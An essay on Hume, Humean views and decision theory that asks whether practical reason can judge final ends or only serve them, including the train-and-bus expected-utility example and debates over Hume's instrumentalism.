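# Does rationality set an agent's ends or only serve them? Hume, the Sophists, Plato, Aristotle and decision theory

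## What does it mean to say that rationality fixes a utility function?

Practical reason is the capacity to decide what to do by thinking about it. Almost all philosophers grant that reasoning can find means to an end. Someone who wants to be in Leeds by noon, for example, can work out which train to catch. Since antiquity, philosophers have disagreed about whether reasoning can also assess what a person ultimately wants. Some think reason takes those wants as given and only serves them. Others think it can also show that something is not worth wanting, or that a person ought to want something she does not yet care about.

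The Greek debate begins with the Sophists, paid teachers of argument and public affairs in the fifth century BCE, and continues through Socrates (about 470–399 BCE) and Plato (about 428–348 BCE) to Aristotle (384–322 BCE). The Humean view, named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), is that reason only serves ends that desire supplies. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that reason itself lays down moral requirements. Modern decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, gets its present form largely from work that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 and Leonard Savage published in 1954.

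Decision theory makes the old dispute more precise. It represents what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, and gives a simple rule for choosing the act that best serves those wants. We can then ask whether being rational constrains those numbers at all.

### Ends, preferences and utilities

An end is what an agent aims at, and a means is whatever helps to bring it about. A means need not cause its end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives these examples: flicking a switch causes a room to light up, but playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, and registering for a conference is a precondition of attending it. Many ends are also means to further ends. A woman buys a ticket to catch a train, catches the train to reach an interview, and wants the interview for the sake of a job. If she wants the job at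 least partly for its own sake, it is a final end. The dispute about reason concerns final ends, since everyone agrees that reasoning can expose a badly chosen means.

A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another. A utility function represents preferences by giving the higher number to whatever the agent prefers. *Rationality* (Blume and Easley 2007) therefore treats preference as basic and utility as a convenient way of writing it down. Someone who chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla wants the chocolate ice cream itself, not as a means of getting utility.

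Suppose two travellers, Ana and Ben, have to reach the same city. The train costs £30 and always arrives on time. The bus costs £10 and arrives on time if the road is clear, but an hour late if it is jammed. Both travellers think there is an 80 per cent chance that the road is clear. Decision theorists divide a problem like this into acts, states and outcomes, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The acts are the options (train or bus). The states are the conditions outside the traveller's control that affect how an act turns out (clear or jammed). The outcomes are what she cares about apart from how she gets there. In this small example, the outcomes stand in for other things the travellers care about. Ana wants to be on time because she has an interview, while Ben is visiting a friend who will not much mind waiting.

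Both travellers rank arriving on time for £10 first, arriving on time for £30 second and arriving late for £10 last. That ranking does not settle which ticket to buy, because the £10 bus might arrive on time or late. The travellers also need a measure of how far apart the outcomes are. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, derived one from people's attitudes to gambles. We assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. We then ask each traveller what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, would be exactly as good as the middle outcome for certain. Ana needs a 95 per cent chance, while Ben needs only 50 per cent.

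| Outcome | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| On time, £10 fare | 1 | 1 |
| On time, £30 fare | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| An hour late, £10 fare | 0 | 0 |

An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For both travellers the bus comes to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The train has only one possible outcome, so its expected utility is 0.95 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so Ana takes the train and Ben takes the bus, although they agree about the facts, the probabilities and even the order of the outcomes. If the chance of a clear road rose to 97 per cent, Ana would take the bus too.

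The scale of these numbers is arbitrary. If all of Ana's utilities were multiplied by 100, or 7 were added to each, she would still take the train. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two people who have identical preferences over three holidays, but one regards the best holiday as a dream come true and the other regards it as the best of a bad lot. So the table does not show that lateness would hurt Ana more than Ben.

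Theorists also disagree about what a preference is. According to revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, statements about preferences only summarise choices. Ana's 0.95 would then just describe which tickets she would buy, with no end behind it to judge. Blume and Easley observe that economists praise this austere view but in practice explain behaviour through beliefs and desires. Most philosophers think a preference is a judgement that explains a choice, and the dispute about ends makes sense only if something like this is true.

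### Three answers

In the strongest sense, rationality would fix a utility function if it settled every number in it, apart from the choice of scale. Any two rational people in Ana's position would then share her 0.95. In a weaker sense, rationality fixes something if it rules out some utility functions. The main answers differ on how much rationality rules out.

One answer is that rationality places no constraints on an agent's ends. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009) calls someone an "extreme Humean" if they hold, without qualification, that no preference can be irrational. A traveller might prefer the train to the bus, the bus to a taxi, and the taxi to the train. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the train would need a higher number than itself. An extreme Humean may find them odd, or expect them to cause her trouble, but will not call them irrational.

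Broome's "moderate Humean" does object to her. On this view, rationality allows any single preference but requires a person's preferences to cohere. Decision theorists define coherence with a short list of axioms, and if a person's preferences satisfy them, some utility function represents those preferences. Rationality does not require any particular function. Ana and Ben both satisfy the axioms, and so would a traveller who consistently preferred to arrive late.

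Coherence can still give a person reason to revise particular desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes a person whose desire for leisure interferes with professional success, which matters more to her. She has grounds for giving leisure lower priority. But those grounds come entirely from her other ends, and someone who cared more about leisure would have equally good grounds for neglecting her career.

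The remaining answer, the substantive view, is that rationality requires or forbids particular ends. Its defenders hold that a utility function can be coherent and still be irrational because of what it ranks high or low. A modest version might forbid only a few ends, such as suffering for its own sake. A more ambitious one would require every rational person to care about her own future, or about morality. The opposing view, the instrumental one, is that rationality concerns only how well an agent serves the ends she has. Most people who hold it today add the moderate Humean's demand for coherence.

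Many Humeans are willing to correct desires before counting them, which makes it easy to draw the line between the two views in the wrong place. Suppose Ben wants to take the bus because he wrongly believes that it follows the coast. A Humean can set that desire aside because it rests on a false belief, without criticising Ben's wish to see the sea. But if a person is calm and has all the facts right, a Humean cannot set aside a desire because its object is bad, since that would require a standard for ends that does not come from the person's own attitudes.

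Decision theory leaves open whether rationality also judges an agent's ends, although it seems at first to support the moderate Humean view. Blume and Easley write that rationality, as economists understand it, concerns efficient pursuit of ends and "not the sensibility of the ends". Donald Hubin, in *What's Special about Humeanism*, finds some form of Humeanism beneath the prevailing theories of rationality in the social sciences and in decision and game theory. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory presents the theory as a "minimal account of rationality" that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. A Platonist could use the expected utility rule to choose between the train and the bus and still think that Ana wants the wrong things in life. Hubin notes that most opponents of Humeanism accept the Humean part and add to it, so the usefulness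 of the rule is no evidence that rationality contains nothing else.

### Coherence and reasons

A person's attitudes can fit together even though she has no good reason to hold them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality therefore distinguishes what it would be coherent for someone to do from what she has reason to do, or ought to do. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her contains gin, but it contains petrol. Pouring from it coheres with her desires and beliefs, but if reasons depend on the actual facts, she has no reason to pour. A Humean can easily accept this case because the woman's end is not at fault.

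The same entry describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. He knows that pressing a certain button will start one, and he intends to press it. His attitudes do not conflict, and he has made no factual mistake. He ought to press the button if a person's reasons come from his desires, but presumably he ought not if they come from what is valuable whether or not he desires it. Defenders of the two views agree that he is coherent but disagree about his reasons, so studying coherence alone will not settle which view is right.

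Keeping the two apart also blocks an argument for the instrumental view. It is irrational to have an end and refuse the means to it, and the argument concludes from this that a person's ends give her reasons to take the means, and that reasons must come from ends. Stephen Darwall criticized this inference in 1983, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) adapts his example. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires a cleaver, but she does not intend to use one. Her attitudes conflict, but it hardly follows that she has a strong reason to pick up the cleaver, since she could end the conflict by giving up her intention to kill Jay.

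Many philosophers conclude that the requirement to take the necessary means to one's ends forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending the means. It does not determine which of these the agent should change. In this form it is a coherence requirement that most Humeans and Kantians accept, and it does not support the claim that ends are beyond criticism. Some philosophers also doubt that there is any reason to be coherent, apart from the reasons for and against the particular attitudes involved.

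### Three questions that run together

"Humean" can describe a view about what moves people, about which ends are open to criticism, or about how to use a word. People often treat an argument for one of these views as an argument for another.

Humeans hold that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, and that some desire must already be in place. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, named this doubt motivational scepticism and distinguished it from content scepticism, the doubt that reason by itself gives any guidance about what to do or aim at. She argued that the motivational doubt has no force of its own. Reasons must be able to move people insofar as they are rational, but rage, grief or illness can prevent this, whether the reasons concern means or ends. One can imagine a creature that works out how to get what it wants and is not moved to act on the result. So someone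 who is unmoved by a reason may simply be failing to respond to it. Korsgaard thinks a rational person needs no special psychological mechanism to act on a good reason, just as she needs none to believe the conclusion of a good argument.

Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, replies that the comparison with belief fails at the most important point. Action sets a body in motion and belief does not, so a defender of pure practical reason must explain where the motive force comes from. Saying that rational people respond to reasons tells us what the word "rational" requires of them, but doesn't explain what moves them. That seems a fair complaint, but it does not show that all ends are beyond criticism. That conclusion needs a further premise, roughly that nothing counts as a reason for a person unless it could move her through desires she already has. Bernard Williams,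 a twentieth-century British philosopher, defended a premise of this kind, and Korsgaard answered that a capacity to respond to reason may itself be part of what a person brings to deliberation.

Whether an end can be irrational is thus a separate question, which the three answers above address. A further question is what the word "rational" covers. Broome and T. M. Scanlon reserve it for coherence. In an example of Broome's, Lois has a piece of fish in front of her that contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she doesn't know about the salmonella, and it would be strange to call her irrational for eating it. Broome infers that rationality depends only on what is in a person's mind, whereas reasons also depend on the world. Defenders of a wider usage reply that, to be rational, people need to respond only to the reasons their evidence makes available. In *Which Reasons?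 Which Rationality?*, Fogal and Worsnip keep both senses, coherence and reasonableness, and argue that the difference between them is deep.

Whether there is a reason against an end, whether seeing that reason would move someone, and whether the end is irrational are separate questions. In one example, a man wants above all to ruin his own health. He has no false beliefs about what this involves, and his other wishes fit with it. Dora thinks there is a decisive reason against his end, but that seeing this reason would never move him by itself, without some desire for it to work on. Because his attitudes cohere, she doesn't call him irrational, only badly mistaken about what is worth wanting. Emil agrees with her about everything except the word, and calls the man irrational. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, warns against trying to settle a problem by defining "rational"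 so that one's preferred answer comes out true, and Dora and Emil disagree about little besides that definition. Frida shares Dora's view of motivation and her use of the word, so she doesn't call the man irrational either. But she denies that there is any reason against his end, so she and Dora disagree about whether he ought to stop.

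## What did Hume say reason can and cannot do?

Hume made his case about reason in two short sections of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In one of them, *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. By "passion" he meant any desire, aversion or emotion, including quiet ones such as kindness to children. He was attacking the view, common among philosophers and ordinary people, that reason and passion fight each other and that people deserve praise when reason wins. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* traces this view back at least to the fourth book of Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics, a later Greek school, as its most prominent defenders.

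Hume had two arguments. The motivation argument is about what gets a person to act, and the representation argument is about whether a passion can conflict with reason at all. Korsgaard's distinction between motivational and content scepticism gives us a reason to keep them apart, because Hume could be right that reason never moves anyone to act and still be wrong that it gives no grounds for criticising what they want.

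### The motivation argument

Hume starts by dividing reasoning into two kinds. We use demonstration to compare ideas, as in arithmetic, and probable reasoning to work out from experience what causes what.

Hume thinks demonstrative reasoning never moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. The arithmetic matters to him only because it helps him judge what effect a payment will have.

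Probable reasoning doesn't move anyone by itself either. Suppose a man expects pain from a bad tooth. His aversion to the pain makes him look for whatever might cause or prevent it. He works out that a dentist could pull the tooth, so he now wants to see a dentist. If he had concluded that the tooth would settle down by itself, he would have stayed at home. His reasoning changes what he does, but the impulse, as Hume puts it, "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". The evidence for this is that if we are indifferent to two things, we don't care at all whether one causes the other.

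Hume then infers that reason cannot hold a passion back. He argues that only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse. If reason could supply one, that impulse would produce an action whenever it met no resistance, and he thinks he has just shown that reason cannot produce actions. Whatever opposes a passion must therefore be another passion. His most famous sentence on the subject follows: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The "ought" is a little odd, because if the argument works, reason cannot be anything else.

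In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume uses this result to argue against the view that we tell right from wrong by reason. Moral opinions influence what people do, since people avoid acts they think unjust and perform others because they feel obliged to. Reason alone has no such influence, so he concludes that the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, this last step seems to need the further principle that if reason alone cannot produce action, and moral judgement does, then reason alone cannot produce moral judgement. Hume never defends that principle. He also has to assume that moral judgements move people without help from any further passion. But a woman who refuses a deal because she judges it unjust may do so only because she already cares about justice. Her judgement would then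 need a passion to move her, just as the man's belief about the dentist does.

### Can a belief produce a desire?

A critic of the motivation argument can object to its list of the kinds of reasoning. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, calls the list a terrible premise for this argument. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning will say it is a further kind, which ends in a decision or a desire, and Hume gives no reason for leaving it off the list.

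The omission weakens Hume's argument less against the opponents he had in mind. *Hume on Rational Final Ends* (Piper, 1988) names two of them, the English rationalists Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston. Clarke thought that a right act fits its circumstances much as quantities stand in proportion in mathematics, and Wollaston thought that wrong acts contradict themselves. Both believed that we discover what is right by the same kind of reasoning that establishes truths in logic, so Hume's list already includes the reasoning they relied on. The premise begs the question only against someone who, like Kant, thinks that reason does more than discover truths.

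The *Treatise* also contains an internal difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Hume notes, he seems to say plainly in Book 1 that beliefs about future pleasures and pains cause passions. His theory of causation also holds that we learn what causes what only from experience, so he can't rule out in advance that a belief might produce a motive. If a traveller learns that an unfamiliar fruit is delicious and comes to want it, reasoning seems to have given him a new desire.

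Piper defends Hume with the example of someone who has been wishing for cherry pie, discovers one on the table and walks towards it. She needed the discovery to act, but it did not move her by itself, because she would have stayed where she was if she had not wanted the pie. That seems right about the pie. The traveller's fruit is a harder case, since he had no wish for it until he formed the belief. Hume could answer that the traveller already had a general desire for pleasure and that the belief only gave it a new object. This preserves the claim that reasoning alone never moves us, but makes it depend on a fact about human psychology, that every new desire grows out of one we already have. Hume's examples make this plausible for fruit and debts, but they do not show that it has to be true of every rational being.

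### The representation argument

Hume's representation argument is meant to show that reason can't judge a desire to be mistaken, which wouldn't follow just from reason never moving anyone. In the *Treatise* he holds that ideas are copies of earlier and livelier experiences, and he understands falsehood as a copy's failure to match its original. But a passion, he says, is not a copy of anything. When he is angry he refers to no other object, any more than when he is thirsty, sick, or over five feet tall. On this view, a passion can't be false.

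Lee, in *The "original existence" argument*, breaks the reasoning into steps, which come to this:

1. Something is contrary to reason only if it represents a thing and fails to match it.
2. Every passion is an "original existence".
3. An original existence is not a copy.
4. Whatever is not a copy is not a representation.
5. So no passion is contrary to reason.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises. In Book 3 Hume repeats the argument and extends it. He says reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood. Our passions, decisions and actions are neither true nor false, so they can't agree with reason or be contrary to it. On this view, someone who feeds the hungry is strictly no more reasonable in doing so than someone who robs them.

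Many readers have objected to Hume's claim that passions represent nothing. Cottrell (2021), in *Representation and Copying in Hume's Treatise and Later Works*, recalls that the Hume scholar Annette Baier called the passage a "very silly paragraph", because Hume says elsewhere that passions have objects. Piper makes the same objection. We hope for something and are afraid of something, and a knotted stomach and a racing heart would not by themselves tell us whether we were feeling grief or fear. Cottrell replies that a passion can have an object without representing it. When we desire a piece of fruit, our idea of the fruit represents it, and the desire is for that fruit because the idea causes the desire. *The Myth of Original Existence* likewise notes that Hume never says that passions contain no ideas.

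Hume may not need to win this dispute, because his argument requires only that passions cannot be true or false. A wish for rain tomorrow is about rain, but a dry day does not make the wish false. A critic who thinks that wanting something involves judging it to be good will reject even this weaker claim.

The premises about copying also have a problem. On Hume's account of sympathy, when I see that a friend is grieving, I form an idea of her grief, and the idea can become so lively that it turns into grief. Cottrell argues that if the idea was a copy, the grief it becomes must be one too. In that case at least one passion is a copy, and Hume cannot show that it represents nothing by saying that passions are never copies.

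The most important premise is that only a false representation can be contrary to reason. Millgram asks why anyone who takes practical reasoning seriously should agree that reason only discovers truth and falsehood, since this excludes from the start any process of correctly arriving at a new desire or intention. Ordinary cases also count against the premise. Suppose a woman intends to be in Leeds at noon and also intends to be in London at noon. Neither intention is true or false, but something has gone wrong. Hume could blame a false belief that she can do both, but if she knows she can't and still has both intentions, there is no false belief to blame. When used against anyone who counts this as a failure of reason, the representation argument assumes what it sets out to prove.

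Millgram offers an explanation of why Hume did not notice this. Hume treated thoughts as something like mental pictures, so a belief in a golden mountain and a daydream about one are the same picture, differing only in brightness. Memories are brighter than beliefs, and beliefs are brighter than imaginings. A desire for a golden mountain has no place on this scale. More evidence that the mountain exists brightens the belief, but neither brightening nor dimming the belief turns it into a desire. Desires therefore could not be pictures, and if reasoning works only on pictures, it can't work on desires. If Millgram is right, people who reject this theory of thought, as nearly everyone now does, can't simply borrow Hume's argument.

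Hume later stopped using this argument. Cottrell finds no trace of it in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) or *A Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), where Hume recast these parts of the *Treatise*. But he kept its conclusion. In a passage of the *Enquiry* that Piper quotes, he says that our ultimate ends "can never, in any case, be accounted for by reason".

### When we may call a passion unreasonable

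Hume allows that a passion, such as a fear or desire, can be called unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone fears a burglar who isn't there, or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end. In Book 3 he combines the two mistakes in the example of a man who mistakes a disagreeable fruit in the distance for a delicious one, then tries to reach it in a way that cannot work. The first mistake is now about the fruit's taste, not its existence, so Hume has widened the first case without saying so. He says no third error "can ever possibly enter into our reasonings concerning actions".

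Even in these cases, Hume thinks the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. When someone convinces the man that the fruit tastes bad, he stops wanting it. When he finds out that his ladder is too short, he no longer wants to fetch it. The passion ends as soon as he sees his mistake, so reason and passion never conflict. Hume adds that such errors are usually innocent, and that we should pity a person who makes them rather than blame him.

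This is true of many desires, but not of some fears. A woman may know that a spider is harmless and still be terrified of it. Hume's test gives a strange result for her. We could call her fear unreasonable, at least loosely, while she believed the spider was dangerous, but not now that she knows better, because no false judgement accompanies it. Millgram accepts the parallel result for desire, agreeing that on Hume's view someone who realises a persimmon is unripe and still wants to eat it is making no mistake.

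Piper finds only one further limit on ends in Hume's text, and it is very weak. If a person wants something that contradicts itself, such as to be fashionably thin and to eat Black Forest tortes on demand, one can fault her for supposing that it is possible. This limit requires only that an end be something a person could have as an end, so it excludes nothing that she could consistently want.

### Three preferences

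Hume gives three examples of preferences that need not involve either of these two faults. He writes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the ...". He also says it is not contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what he acknowledges to be his lesser good to his greater.

Hume says it is not contrary to reason to let the world perish to save one's finger from a scratch, or to ruin oneself to spare a stranger a moment's discomfort. The first choice shows monstrously little concern for other people, and the second shows absurdly little for oneself. If neither is contrary to reason, then reason requires neither morality nor self-interest. Hume says the same of preferring one's own "acknowledged" lesser good to a greater one. This preference is stranger still, because both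 goods belong to the same person, who knows which is greater and wants the other more. Hume sees no mystery in it. He says a trivial good can produce the stronger desire in the right circumstances, just as a well-placed one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds.

Lecture notes from the University of Texas raise a possible conflict with Hume's earlier claim that the prospect of pleasure or pain always gives rise to a passion. The two claims seem compatible, because the thought of the greater good may always produce some desire for it, but that desire need not be the strongest.

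Hume still allows us to condemn people for what they want. He says actions can be laudable or blameable, although they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable, and he thinks the blame comes from our feelings. Reason neither approves nor condemns any preference that is free of false judgement, so even the usual willingness to put up with a scratched finger to save the world is neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

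He supports this with the example of an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that overtops the oak and kills it. The sapling has the same relation to the oak as a murderer has to the parent he kills, because each destroys what produced it. Nobody thinks the sapling is guilty, so comparing relations can't be how we discover the murderer's guilt. Someone may object that the murderer chose to kill and the sapling did not. Hume answers that the choice is only a different cause of the same relation. He dismisses the objection too quickly, because the murderer knows whom he is killing and means to do it, and a rationalist can reasonably count that among the relations that matter.

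Hume also criticised people who neglect their own good. In another passage that Piper quotes, from the *Enquiry*, he says that those who give in to present pleasure bring "lasting shame and sorrow" on themselves. He attributes this to a lack of "strength of mind", which he explains without giving reason any power over desire.

### Calm passions

If reason never opposes desire, Hume has to explain why it often feels as if it does. A woman might write a furious email to her employer and then delete it. She would probably say that reason had overcome her anger. Hume would say that a quieter desire had overcome it, perhaps her concern for her future. She worked out by reasoning that she might lose her job over the email, but reasoning didn't make her want to keep the job.

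On Hume's account, she misdescribes what happened because reasoning and some desires feel much the same. Reasoning usually produces no noticeable emotion, and neither do what he calls the calm passions. These include instincts such as benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children, along with a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. Hume says they are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to 17th and 18th Century Theories of Emotions*, he borrowed the distinction between calm and violent passions from the philosopher Francis Hutcheson. The same passion can take either form. Resentment, for example, is often calm, but a fresh injury can make it violent.

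A calm passion can be a strong one. In *Of the causes of the violent passions*, Hume observes that once a passion has become a settled principle of action, it usually stops causing agitation, because habit and its own force have overcome whatever opposed it. Someone who has saved money every month for thirty years may feel nothing when she does it again. For Hume, strength of mind is the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones, and nobody has it all the time. He can therefore explain both why people often knowingly act against their interests and why they sometimes resist a violent passion to pursue those interests.

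It is hard to see how we could mistake a calm passion for reasoning, as Hume says we do, because he also says that we cannot be wrong about our own impressions, and passions are impressions. *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul* proposes that calm passions differ from violent ones because they leave our usual ways of thinking undisturbed, not because we don't feel them. We could then feel a calm desire and still confuse it with reason, because it does not disrupt our thinking.

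Hume can use calm passions to answer an objection from experience, but they are not further evidence that reason is powerless. Someone who believes that reason stopped the woman from sending her email would expect her to notice the same anger, the same thought about her job and the same change of mind. Hume credits a desire because he thinks he has already shown that nothing else could have stopped her. Piper notes that in the *Enquiry* Hume attributes our settled preferences to calm passions and asks what else could "pronounce any object eligible or the contrary".

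Calmness does not make an end more rational either. Piper remarks that it is not unusual for someone to be calm, biased and convinced that her own interests come first. A man may calmly plan his revenge for years, and on Hume's account his wish for it is neither more nor less reasonable than a sudden rage.

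## Is the modern instrumental definition of rationality really Hume's?

Economists and philosophers often define a rational person as someone who takes the best available means to her ends, whatever those ends are. Many of them credit this definition to Hume, but the attribution is fairly recent. Millgram recalls that when the philosopher Aurel Kolnai criticised this view earlier in the twentieth century, he attributed it to Aristotle. Hume certainly held that reason doesn't choose our final ends. But the definition also implies that a person who knowingly neglects the means to her ends is irrational, and it is much less clear that Hume believed this.

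### The case for crediting Hume

Piper calls the modern view the utility-maximisation model and finds both halves of it in Hume. The positive half is that reason discovers the most efficient means to our final ends, and that we act rationally when we use it successfully to do this. The negative half is that reason supplies no test for the ends themselves. Piper does not find the result attractive, because the model counts the billionaire Howard Hughes as rational in his last years, when he wanted to lie drugged in a dark, sealed room, watching old films and seeing nobody, provided he pursued this efficiently. But Piper thinks Hume meant what he wrote and that commentators should not try to rescue him from it.

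The evidence for the positive half is that Hume always describes reasoning as useful for something else, as arithmetic was to his merchant. He also says in the *Enquiry* that reasoning only directs impulses that come from appetite or inclination. Another passage from that book, quoted in Dorsey's *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered* (2008), seems to support the same reading. Hume says that a man who is asked why he exercises will answer that he wants to stay healthy, and if asked why he wants that, he will answer that sickness is painful. If he is then asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason, because he has reached an ultimate end.

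Modern defenders have turned this picture into a theory of reasons for action. According to Mason's *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason* (2005), the theory holds that all of a person's reasons originate in her desires, and that a reason can pass from an end only to something that would cause that end or be part of it. James Dreier, one of the theory's best-known defenders, thinks that instrumental reason has a special status because nobody could have any reasons without it.

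The demand for coherent preferences can be defended in the same spirit. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen proposed a pragmatic test, under which a rule about preferences is a requirement of rationality only if people who break it do worse by their own standards. The traveller whose preferences among train, bus and taxi are circular might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the ticket she started with. If so, McClennen's test would make coherence another means to her ends.

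None of the passages from Hume quite contains the modern definition, however. In them Hume describes what reason can find out and how that affects what we do, but he doesn't say that someone who ignores its findings is irrational. His predecessor Hutcheson came closer. In a passage Piper quotes in a footnote, Hutcheson writes that a man "acts reasonably" if he considers the actions in his power, forms true opinions about their tendencies, and chooses the one that will obtain "the highest degree" of what his instincts incline him to. This is very nearly a rule for maximising utility. Hume agreed with Hutcheson about a great deal, but wrote that actions can be neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

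### Knowing the means and not taking them

If Hume was serious about that, he could not call any choice of means irrational. Even his loose sense of "unreasonable" requires a false belief, but under the modern definition a person can be irrational without one.

Millgram imagines wanting a persimmon and knowing there is one on top of the refrigerator. He has no competing desire, yet he does not come to want to fetch it. A modern instrumentalist would say he is irrational, since he has an end, knows the means and is not moved to take them. On Millgram's reading of Hume, he has made no mistake. In most people, wanting the fruit would lead to a desire to fetch it, which is lucky for them, but this is only a fact about how desires arise.

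Millgram concludes that Hume did not believe in practical reasoning of any kind, including reasoning from ends to means. He thinks that even Hume's famous image of reason as the slave of the passions fits the instrumental reading badly. On that reading, reason supplies both information and new desires for the means, and an agent who rejects those desires while keeping the original ones is irrational. Reason would then be giving orders to the passions, which does not fit the role of a slave.

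Defenders of the usual reading often point out that Hume says reason "alone" cannot produce action, which seems to leave room for reason to produce it with the help of a desire. Millgram answers that nearly all reasoning needs premises. If instrumental reasoning takes desires as some of its premises, it can need a desire and still be reasoning, just as a detective's inference needs evidence and is still reasoning. Millgram concludes that Hume must have meant instead that reasoning ends when it reaches a judgement, and that a passion then has to produce the action.

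Some readers find this view too implausible to attribute to Hume. Nicholas Sturgeon, whom Millgram quotes, found it hard to believe that Hume took his own strict account of reasonableness seriously. Millgram replies that interpreters who always choose the more plausible reading will never learn anything from a philosopher who disagrees with them. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show what Hume thought throughout his life. Millgram himself finds a "distinctly instrumentalist cast" in the *Enquiry* passage about exercise and health. He suggests that Hume may have softened his position after giving up the idea that thoughts of the same thing can differ only in brightness.

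### Korsgaard's reading and Radcliffe's reply

Jean Hampton also concluded that Hume had no place for practical reason, and Korsgaard later reached a similar view. In 1986 Korsgaard had read Hume as accepting reasoning about means and doubting whether reason could do more. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) she argued that he could not even accept the principle that whoever wills an end must will the necessary means. Mason sets out her two arguments for this.

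One is about necessity. Korsgaard thinks that a principle of reason has to guide a person, so that she acts because she sees that her end requires her to. But the only necessity Hume recognises is the kind that links cause and effect, and he explains it by an observer's expectation that the effect will follow the cause. Hume can predict that a man with a bad tooth will go to the dentist, but he cannot say that the man's wish to be rid of the pain requires him to go. At best, on Korsgaard's reading, the man could make the same prediction about himself.

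Korsgaard also argues that nobody could break the instrumental principle as Hume would have to understand it. On her reading of Hume, a person's end is whatever the person wants most, and we judge what that is by what the person does. Suppose a student says that her end is to finish her thesis, but she spends every evening watching films. On this account, watching films was her end all along, and she took effective means to it. A rule that nobody can break gives no guidance, and Korsgaard thinks this explains why Hume never describes a person who has the facts right but still fails to take the means to an end.

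This argument probably gives Hume too crude a view of ends. He can say that the student has a calm desire to finish her thesis but lacks the strength of mind to act on it. He could not call this a failure of reason, though, so Korsgaard may be right about the principle even if she is wrong about how Hume would identify the student's ends.

Radcliffe (1997), in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*, defends the traditional view that Hume was an instrumentalist. She thinks her critics assume that practical reasoning must end in a command that it would be irrational to disobey. She requires instead that it reach a conclusion about what to do and be able to help cause the action. In her example, a woman feels displeasure when she considers cruelty from an impartial point of view, and so comes to believe that she ought to avoid it. She works out that talking about her success in front of a certain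 friend would be cruel, and concludes that she ought to keep quiet.

Only the middle step, about the effect on her friend, is an exercise of reason in Hume's strict sense. The first belief comes from a feeling, and because the feeling also motivates her, the conclusion can influence what she does. Radcliffe can point to places where Hume connects reason and choice directly. In discussing animals, for instance, Hume says that we are "guided by reason and design" when we fit means to ends.

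Suppose the woman boasts anyway. Mason notes that Radcliffe's Hume calls her less than fully virtuous, not irrational. Radcliffe treats prudence the same way. Hume admires a man whose skill in business gets him out of difficulties, but he explains this esteem by our sympathy with people who benefit from such a quality. The man's prudence is a virtue, and someone without it lacks a good trait but breaks no rule of reason.

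Radcliffe therefore gives good grounds for saying that Hume had a theory of reasoning about means. Her account does not show that he held the modern definition, because that definition counts people who neglect the means to their ends as irrational. Much of her disagreement with Millgram and Korsgaard is about what should be called "practical reasoning". All three can agree that Hume never recognised a purely practical failure of reason.

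### Felt desires and consistent rankings

Expected utility theory requires a person to take the means to her ends and also to have preferences that form a consistent ranking. The economist Robert Sugden, in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory* (2006), argues that Hume's theory of desire does not support this second requirement. Sugden takes literally Hume's claim that actions cannot be rational or irrational. On his reading, Hume offered a psychology of choice that explains how feelings lead to actions, and it is complete without a standard of rational choice.

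Sugden's argument depends on what a desire is. Many modern philosophers treat a desire as an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false. Ana, who has an interview to get to, wants it to be true that she arrives on time. If her desires are attitudes of this kind, we can ask how she ranks possible states of affairs and whether her rankings are consistent. According to Sugden, Hume thought of a desire as a felt motivation with no propositional content. When Ana pictures herself walking in late, she feels uneasy, and the feeling pushes her towards the train. This feeling is more like thirst than a judgment that arriving late is worse than paying £30.

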